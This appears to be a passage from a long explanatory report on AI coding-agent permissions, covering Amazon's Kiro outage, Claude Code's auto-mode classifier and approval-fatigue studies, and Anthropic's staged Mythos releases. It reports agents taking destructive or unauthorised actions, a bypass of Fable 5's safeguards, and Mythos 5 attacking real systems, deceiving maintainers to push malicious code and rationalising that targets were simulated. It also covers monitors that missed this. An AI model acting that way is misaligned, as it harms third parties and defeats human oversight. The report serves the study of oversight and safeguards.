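Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking their use. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* repeated the figure. The target covered AI tools in general, not just Kiro. The Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*, which cites other news organisations, reported in February that Amazon also considered employees' AI use in their evaluations.

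The Financial Times did not say when Amazon set the target. But if Amazon was already measuring use in December, it knew how many engineers used the tools before it required peer review for production access, and so before it had good control over what the tools could reach.

An engineer who asks Kiro for help with one function would count toward a weekly target as much as one who lets it repair a live service. The target therefore doesn't require anyone to leave an agent unattended, but it is also a poor measure of trust. Engineers who know their manager is counting may use an agent for work where they would otherwise have avoided it, and may hesitate to report that it went badly. Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* that Amazon later said 83% of its engineers used Kiro. This would be better evidence of their confidence in Kiro if they had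 been free not to use it. A count of how often they rejected or undid its changes would be more useful for deciding what it may do.

### The disputed briefing note of March 2026

In early March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious failures in one week, including one that stopped customers from completing purchases for nearly six hours. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, called engineers to a "deep dive" meeting. In his briefing note, he described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. He also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Treadwell added that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

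Someone removed the reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw both versions. Another Fortune article credits CNBC with reporting the deletion and says that CNBC and the Financial Times both saw the original wording.

Amazon denied much of this. It wrote that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that AWS was not affected. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI, and told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

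Amazon oddly called the cause of the one incident "unrelated to AI", even though an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The old wiki page and the engineer's trust in the advice both contributed, but so did the tool. By Amazon's account, though, the AI only gave an answer and a person acted on it, so unlike the December outage, this was not a failure of an agent's permissions.

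Business Insider's *Amazon orders 90-day reset after code mishaps cause millions of lost orders* gives a less favourable account. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. An internal review named Amazon Q as one of the primary contributors. This may be the same incident as the one involving the wiki. If so, Amazon and its internal reviewers described it very differently.

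The deletion from the briefing note may have been an honest correction, if Treadwell's first draft had blamed AI for more than the evidence supported, or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. The internal review makes it less likely that AI was irrelevant, but it covers only one incident and does not establish a trend. Whatever the motive, removing a suspected factor without explanation would have made it harder for the engineers at the meeting to learn what had contributed to the failures.

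Business Insider reported that Amazon had begun a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. According to NDTV, engineers had to document changes to these systems and get two reviews before deploying them. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says the purpose was to add "controlled friction" in high-impact areas. These requirements may resolve the dispute over approvals. If they covered every change, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while still requiring more people to check AI-assisted work.

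A rule for every change would also be better than one for AI-assisted changes alone. When most engineers use AI every week, it is hard to say which changes are "AI-assisted", and an engineer in a hurry could avoid the extra approval by not mentioning the tool. The existing checks also needed repair. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a digest of Business Insider's report, says that in some of the failures the requirement that two people authorise a change was "either lacking or bypassed". The shopping site and AWS are separate businesses, but both had let changes through without a second person's approval.

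### Replit's response and Amazon's

| | Replit, July 2025 | AWS, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First public explanation | Within days of the customer's posts | February 2026, after a newspaper report |
| Cause the company named | An agent in development could delete live data | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Main fix | A structural limit: the agent cannot change the live database | An added human check: peer review for production access |
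| Timing of the fix | Days for new apps, nearly eleven months for the last old ones | After the outage and before late February |

Replit was more open, though Masad had little choice, because Lemkin was describing the events online as they happened. Amazon could keep its outage quiet because no customer had complained about it. Companies do not normally publish a detailed account of such a small interruption. But Amazon was selling Kiro to other companies, whose engineers could make the same mistake with their own roles. A warning in December would have helped them.

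Replit's main fix is stronger than Amazon's peer review. It works even when the user is tired or inexperienced, and a customer can test it by asking the agent to delete a record from the live database of a practice app. Peer review depends on colleagues reading carefully every time, and outsiders cannot test it.

Amazon had a harder problem than Replit. Replit's agent builds apps and rarely needs to alter customer records, so Replit could remove that power without making the agent much less useful. An agent that repairs live services has to change them, and no simple limit can separate every good repair from every bad one. Human review makes sense for the changes the agent is still allowed to make. But Amazon could still have barred the agent from deleting an entire environment and used its reviewers' time on less obvious risks.

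### User error or AI error

Amazon had good reason to draw this distinction. A person with the same role could have deleted the same environment by hand, and a better model would not have narrowed the role's permissions. A company that blames the AI may wait for the next version and leave everyone's access unchanged. By blaming the role, Amazon at least identified something it could fix immediately.

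But a role allowed the deletion, and an agent chose it. Correcting either would have prevented the outage, so the human mistake in the role's permissions does not excuse the agent's choice. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even at the same error rate, an agent that makes ten times as many changes as a person will make ten times as many mistakes.

The distinction may matter a great deal in deciding who should pay or apologise. It matters much less to whoever sets the agent's permissions, who needs to know what the agent can reach and what it is likely to do there. People will keep misconfiguring roles, so a permission that is safe only if every role is configured correctly is too wide. Whoever sets the permissions should also count the December deletion in Kiro's track record, because Kiro chose the action, regardless of who made it possible.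 If one engineer's access was broader than Amazon expected, they should find out how many other roles are too broad before letting agents use them.

Masad treated the loss of Lemkin's database as a mistake that the product should have made impossible. Replit could have blamed user error, as Amazon did, because Lemkin had put live data into a database that the agent could change, had apparently not read the guide to rollback, and had believed what the agent told him. But the natural response to user error would have been a warning to customers, and the next customer to overlook it could have lost a database too.

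Tangermann reports that about half a year after the memo that favoured Kiro, Amazon gave its engineers access to two rival coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On Amazon's own explanation of the December failure, any of these agents could delete a live environment if an engineer started it under a role that was too broad, so switching from Kiro to another agent would not remove the risk.

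## Claude Code: users approve fewer actions and interrupt more often

Anthropic makes Claude Code, one of the two outside agents that Amazon made available to its engineers. Claude Code usually runs on a programmer's computer, where it can edit files, run commands and use the network. Unless an employer has set limits, the programmer alone decides how much of this it may do without asking. Anthropic's figures show that experienced users let the agent do more without asking than new users do, but growing trust is only one of several possible reasons.

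### The settings

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running each command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This protected users who read the requests, but nobody could start a long task and walk away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid the prompts. Users could run the agent in a sandbox, which isolates its commands from the rest of the computer, but sandboxes take effort to configure and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. They could also choose "dangerously skip permissions", which lets the agent act without asking.

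In IMDA's terms, the skip option increases an agent's autonomy, and a sandbox limits its action-space. An agent that never asks for permission is much less dangerous in a sandbox that holds nothing valuable, so anyone who uses the skip option should also use a sandbox.

Anthropic added auto mode on 24 March 2026, the day Simon Willison published *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In this mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August, and later for nearly all customers. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes six settings.

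| Setting | What the agent may do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project and run commands that change nothing |
| Accept edits | Also create, edit and delete files in the project folder |
| Plan | Explore and propose a plan, but not edit until the user approves it |
| Auto | Whatever the user's rules and the classifier allow |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or has it in advance; the software refuses the rest |
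| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

Users can also write rules for particular actions, and a rule that denies an action blocks it in every mode. The classifier blocks actions that the user has forbidden in the conversation, for example by saying "don't push", but compaction can remove that instruction, as may have happened to Summer Yue's instruction.

### The study of February 2026

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some of the data were single actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, but the findings about trust come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. To compare new and experienced users, the researchers took people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and grouped their sessions by how many earlier sessions each person had.

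| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4 (August) | 3.3 (December) |

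A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The "longest turns" are at the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in a thousand lasted longer. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed, so the near doubling in length describes the most ambitious uses of the agent, not ordinary ones. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

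Auto mode did not exist yet, so under full automatic approval neither a person nor a classifier checked actions before the agent took them. Anthropic suggests that experienced users moved from reviewing actions beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. It calls the gradual rise in automatic approval a sign of "a steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that some users may just have been changing a default that did not suit them.

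The rise in interruptions fits this interpretation, but it would probably have happened even if users had not become more watchful. Users who approve each action can correct the agent by refusing one, but once they turn off the prompts, they have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Users also sometimes interrupt when the agent has not made a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

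Interventions fell among Anthropic's own staff, and the company presents this as good news, as it does the rise in interruptions among customers. The two trends can both be good because the customer figure measures interruptions per turn, while the staff figure measures interventions per session. The staff figure is more persuasive because the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's employees are not typical users.

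### Whether users' trust was earned

The study compares people at different levels of experience, so part of the difference may come from which users stayed. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 are still active at 750 sessions but only 30 of the 80 are, the rate has doubled to 40% without anyone changing a setting. This is a serious possibility because few people who disliked the agent would have used it that much. Someone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five sessions a day.

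People could also have turned off the prompts because they never wanted them, or because they got tired of them. Each explanation would show up differently in the records.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The agent earned trust | Users widen the permission after good results, and narrow it after a damaging mistake or for a riskier task |
| Satisfied users stay | Each person's setting hardly changes, while cautious users leave |
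| Users disliked the default | Most switch once, early on, whatever the agent's results |
| Users tired of the prompts | Answers become faster as prompts mount, deliberate errors get through, and then users switch |

To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time, including those who left, and link each change of setting to what the agent had just done. It could also randomly assign new users to start with automatic or manual approval. If both groups mostly keep the setting they started with, the setting is little evidence of trust or distrust. The best evidence of earned trust would be users withdrawing a permission after the agent performs badly, which a rising average can't show.

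Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed the same 400 reviewers over time as they decided whether to accept AI agents' code into open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Approvals of human-written code in these projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. They also left 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their experience than in the first. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would still inspect the code closely.

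That is only weak evidence for habit, since a careful reviewer who finds fewer faults will also leave fewer comments, and the study did not measure whether the code had improved. Claude Code also accounted for less than 2% of the reviews. The study does show that individuals can become more approving, so the departure of dissatisfied users may not explain the whole rise among Claude Code's users.

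The same person may also have several motives. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, but also on time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of a mistake. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. For example, a programmer who approves ten commands before a deadline may well want to be asked about the next one.

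### What a 93% approval rate means

In its account of building auto mode, Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. If 20 of 1,000 prompts were for dangerous actions, a careful user might refuse all 20, plus 50 harmless but unwanted ones, and so approve 93%. A user who refused 7% of prompts at random would also approve 93%, but would stop only one or two of the dangerous actions. The approval rate alone therefore doesn't show how carefully users review prompts. By August 2026 it had risen to 97%, which could reflect either a better agent or more tired users.

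Planted errors can show which it is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused six that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%.

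The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But unless each tester saw the dangerous command at a random point, the lower figure may partly reflect the kind of person who gets through 50 prompts. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so the 13.6% probably understates how careful people are on a live system. It is still so low that few companies should count on staff to catch a dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

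People do better with fewer and clearer requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. Yan compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and standing rules that participants wrote. Judging by the published differences, participants who approved each action stopped about 60% of the overreaching ones, slightly more than automated review did. They made only 18 decisions, about everyday matters such as spending money or deleting something, which are easier to understand than a line of code.

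The standing rules stopped only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Those rules postponed the decision but gave little protection, because participants approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

Even an attentive user may not be able to tell from a prompt what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 began with permission checks bypassed.

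### How often auto mode is wrong

In auto mode, reading files and editing ordinary files in the project folder don't need the classifier's review, since programmers can usually undo edits with version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Shell commands, network requests and most other actions first go through a fast check that tends to block too much. Anything it flags gets a slower second check. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it towards approval. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

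For the first version, Anthropic published three error rates:

- Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from its employees' work.
- It wrongly allowed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.
- It wrongly allowed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

The practical effect depends on how many overeager actions the agent attempts, which these tests did not measure.

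| Overeager actions among 1,000 | Acceptable actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 8.5 |

In the middle row, auto mode would stop about 12 actions, eight of them rightly, and let one or two of the ten overeager actions through. With no checks, all ten would go through. The 17% miss rate is based on only nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took the 52 from cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed.

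In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some code, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic called auto mode a clear improvement on skipping permissions, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

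Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer cluster. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%. Of these, 51 were file edits, which the classifier did not review. When the agent lacked the command for deleting a stored item, it sometimes edited the file that listed the items instead. The classifier allowed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did review. These rates do not contradict the 17%, because Ji and colleagues chose tasks in which permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse.

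In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks on a newer version for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). Claude Code's classifier allowed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. They also tested coding agents from two other companies, and found that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the information the agent had gathered. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own.

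Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change. Claude Code's classifier judged the same actions again with and without the sentence. Adding it cut wrong approvals from 16 of 24 to two, and wrong blocks from 42% to 2%. When the agent started the tasks afresh with the sentence included, it proposed no unauthorised actions. The researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete, but a busy user's version will often leave something out. Still, writing down the operating domain helped more here than using a stronger model as the checker. The result also suggests an advantage of human review, because users who read the prompt know whose files they meant.

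### No outside review before the permission widens

A Claude Code user can switch from manual approval to auto mode with a few keystrokes, whereas Doctronic has to satisfy Utah's officials before its AI may renew prescriptions without prior review. Nobody checks how many tasks the agent has completed for that user, how many of its mistakes the user noticed, or whether the user has ever tried to stop it. Skipping these checks is reasonable when the agent can damage only the user's own work. But Anthropic reports that its classifier once stopped Claude from killing processes across some 2,000 units of a computing cluster and deleting training jobs on hundreds of chips, which would presumably have affected many people besides the user.

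Since August, most users have had wider permissions without choosing them, because Anthropic changed the default for everyone who had not set their own. A high rate of automatic approval is therefore no longer evidence of users' trust. The number of people who return to manual approval, and what happened just before they did, would now be more informative.

Anthropic collected evidence before changing the default and published much of it. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

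The company also paid for outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, attacked the classifier, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it, cutting its miss rate on such attacks from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried to trick Claude with hostile instructions hidden in material it read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. Those attempts covered 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on the success rate for a new scenario is about 4%, rather than the 0.4% that would apply if all 720 attempts were independent.

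In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists such attacks. He doubts that any version could stop an agent from following a project's plausible instructions to install a malicious package. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

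An employer can provide some of the missing review. Administrators can turn auto mode off, block particular actions or require a person to approve them. They still have to rely mostly on Anthropic's figures for how well the classifier works, but they can count failures in their own projects. They also know which systems and files belong to whom, and can write this into the agent's instructions and rules before letting it work alone.

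## Claude Mythos: a model released to selected users first

Anyone who installs Claude Code can choose among its settings, but Anthropic permits hacking depending on who the user is. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, calls this approach differential access. Anthropic has applied it to one line of models since April 2026, including in these three releases.

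| Release | Open to everyone | Open to selected users |
|---|---|---|
| April | Nothing | Mythos Preview, for 11 partners and over 40 other organisations |
| June | Fable 5, which blocks cybersecurity requests that might be harmful | Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners |
| November | Fable 5.2, which passes many cybersecurity and biology questions to weaker models | Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2, for organisations whose applications Anthropic approves |

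### April: a head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and had no plans to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and similar abilities would soon spread to less careful developers. To give defenders a head start, Project Glasswing let partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that blocked the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try the safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

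Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws previously unknown to software makers, including some in every major operating system and browser. It gave details only of flaws that developers had already patched, such as a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. This lets Anthropic commit to a claim without helping attackers, but it doesn't show how serious the flaws are or how much people helped the model find them.

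In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who raised the question of human help and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Restricting access to a model always has this drawback, because fewer people can check whether it is as dangerous as its developer believes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had access to the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found it more capable than earlier models, especially in simulated multi-step attacks. But the institute could not determine whether it could attack well-defended systems, as Tom Quinn reported for the technology site Digit. AISI also tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. The model never did so spontaneously, but it continued existing sabotage about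 twice as often as the older Opus 4.6 did. The institute could not rule out that the model behaved differently because it recognised the tests.

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

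### Whether the danger was real

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research organisation Epoch AI, examines the public evidence for Anthropic's alarm. It treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, because an attacker needs both.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks of the ability to exploit flaws into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend. Much of Mythos Preview's jump came from four benchmarks, one of them Anthropic's own, so this outside check relied partly on the developer's figures.

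The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws rose to about 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But spending on the search rose too, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, but that its advantage in finding flaws was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

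This supports the restriction, though for a narrower reason than Anthropic gave. Earlier models could already find many flaws, but Mythos Preview was much better at turning them into working attacks. Such a restriction may help for about seven months, since on the earlier trend other models would have reached the same level by about November. The restriction therefore gave defenders some months to repair their software.

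### June: a public version and a shutdown

Nolan (2026) recalls in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, two months after introducing a model it had initially deemed too dangerous to release. The change was in the safeguards. Classifiers, like the one that checks actions in Claude Code, block requests and answers that might help an attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests as well. A trick that gets only slightly past the classifiers will then usually reach something harmless. The drawback is that the classifiers refuse some legitimate requests from programmers.

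On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

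Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Figures from CAISI would have been better evidence than Anthropic's account of its judgement.

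If Anthropic's comparison is right, the government's response was out of proportion to the danger. No agreed scale existed for how serious a bypass is, and Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The export order was also crude, because it cut users off from everything the models did, not just the hacking. California's DMV, by contrast, could take Waymo's cars off freeways and leave the rest of the service running. Anthropic has promised to give government testers early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, which might reveal such a bypass before millions of people depend on the model.

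### November: access by application

In October Anthropic replaced the selected list with applications. Security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access, depending on their work, and the Glasswing members moved into one of them. A similar programme covers life sciences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send Fable's flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and its flagged biology questions to Opus 5. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

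With the release, Anthropic published new scores on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks. Mythos Preview had scored 29%. Mythos 5.2 scored 76%, and Opus 5.5, a model Anthropic offers for everyday work, scored 68% with its safeguards off. If the tasks are comparable, Anthropic's everyday model is now much better at hacking than Mythos Preview, which the company withheld in April. Safeguards keep the public from using that ability, so the safety of the public release depends on how often they fail, which these scores don't measure.

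According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), the 5.2 models were Anthropic's first since 5 November, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside report on the company. That report assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, so it did not test the safeguards either.

Vetting applicants is a reasonable way to help defenders without helping everyone else, but it provides evidence only about the user. An honest user's agent may still go too far, as AISI discovered in July.

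### The July test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainers. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing harm.

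Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%, and the other five models never did in their 44 runs. Vetting users would not have prevented this, since few could be more trustworthy than a government safety institute.

AISI's response was a good example of learning from an incident. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour, but the conduct had gone on since 25 July because nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI notified GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and made the incident public on 4 August. It also admitted that it had contributed by not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone, by mistakenly making some tasks look impossible, and by keeping internet access on by default as the models became more capable.

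The institute no longer allows internet access by default. It has also begun adding checks that each task has a permitted solution, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. These corrections are sensible because they don't depend on the agent behaving well. But companies that use Mythos on their own networks may not have such controls, so they also need to know why the agent acted as it did.

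### Anthropic revises its explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. It described these as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation.

In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original session and given it clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the conduct to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It acknowledged that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what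 Claude had written.

Anthropic's first search had also missed a fourth incident, which the company found while gathering records for METR, the organisation it had asked to investigate. In the September assessment, Anthropic reassured readers that Claude had neither coordinated with other agents nor concealed its actions in any of the four incidents. But AISI had reported both behaviours in its own test, which the assessment did not cover. Anyone who looked only at Anthropic's own incidents would therefore have underestimated how badly Claude could behave.

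### The October accounts

Anthropic and AISI analysed the July test separately and published their results on 23 October. AISI replayed the exercise in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not make it attack less (AISI, 2026). In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

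The two largely agree about Mythos 5, and both found it the most aggressive model they tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the accounts differ on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but wrote more often that they were being tested.

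Anthropic had found the same difficulty in September, when it recreated one of its own incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took the action only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

The 30% could overestimate or underestimate what these models would do on the real internet. If they attack only when they correctly recognise a simulation, the real rate could be close to zero. If "this is simulated" is an excuse, as it seems to have been for Mythos 5, they could use it on the real internet too. If some of the other 70% held back because they recognised a test, the real rate could be above 30%.

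Even so, the newer models are probably better. They attacked much less than Mythos 5 in the same replication, and Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But nobody yet knows how much better they are outside a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when a model has written that the situation is simulated. This is prudent, because otherwise people could dismiss any failure in which the model had mentioned the test.

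Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company has since added tests for it, including an exercise with no permitted solution, and now sets requirements for partners who run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. When it tried its monitoring on the earlier incidents, new monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. This result is more believable because Anthropic also published a failure. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

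### The developer as its own judge

Anthropic produced most of the evidence about Mythos and also decided who could use it, whereas Utah's officials rely on Doctronic's data but the state decides what the company's AI may do. A developer is well placed to do much of this work because it knows its models best and can test them before anyone else, and Anthropic did publish results that embarrassed it. But a developer that relied only on its own tests would have missed a good deal. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in June, AISI uncovered the misconduct in July, and Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing for METR's investigation. A developer also earns money when it judges the evidence sufficient, and state laws on audits and incident reports only partly reduce that conflict of interest.

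In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer thought their employers' strongest models were safe to release. These models were far more capable than the public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees expected a solution, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

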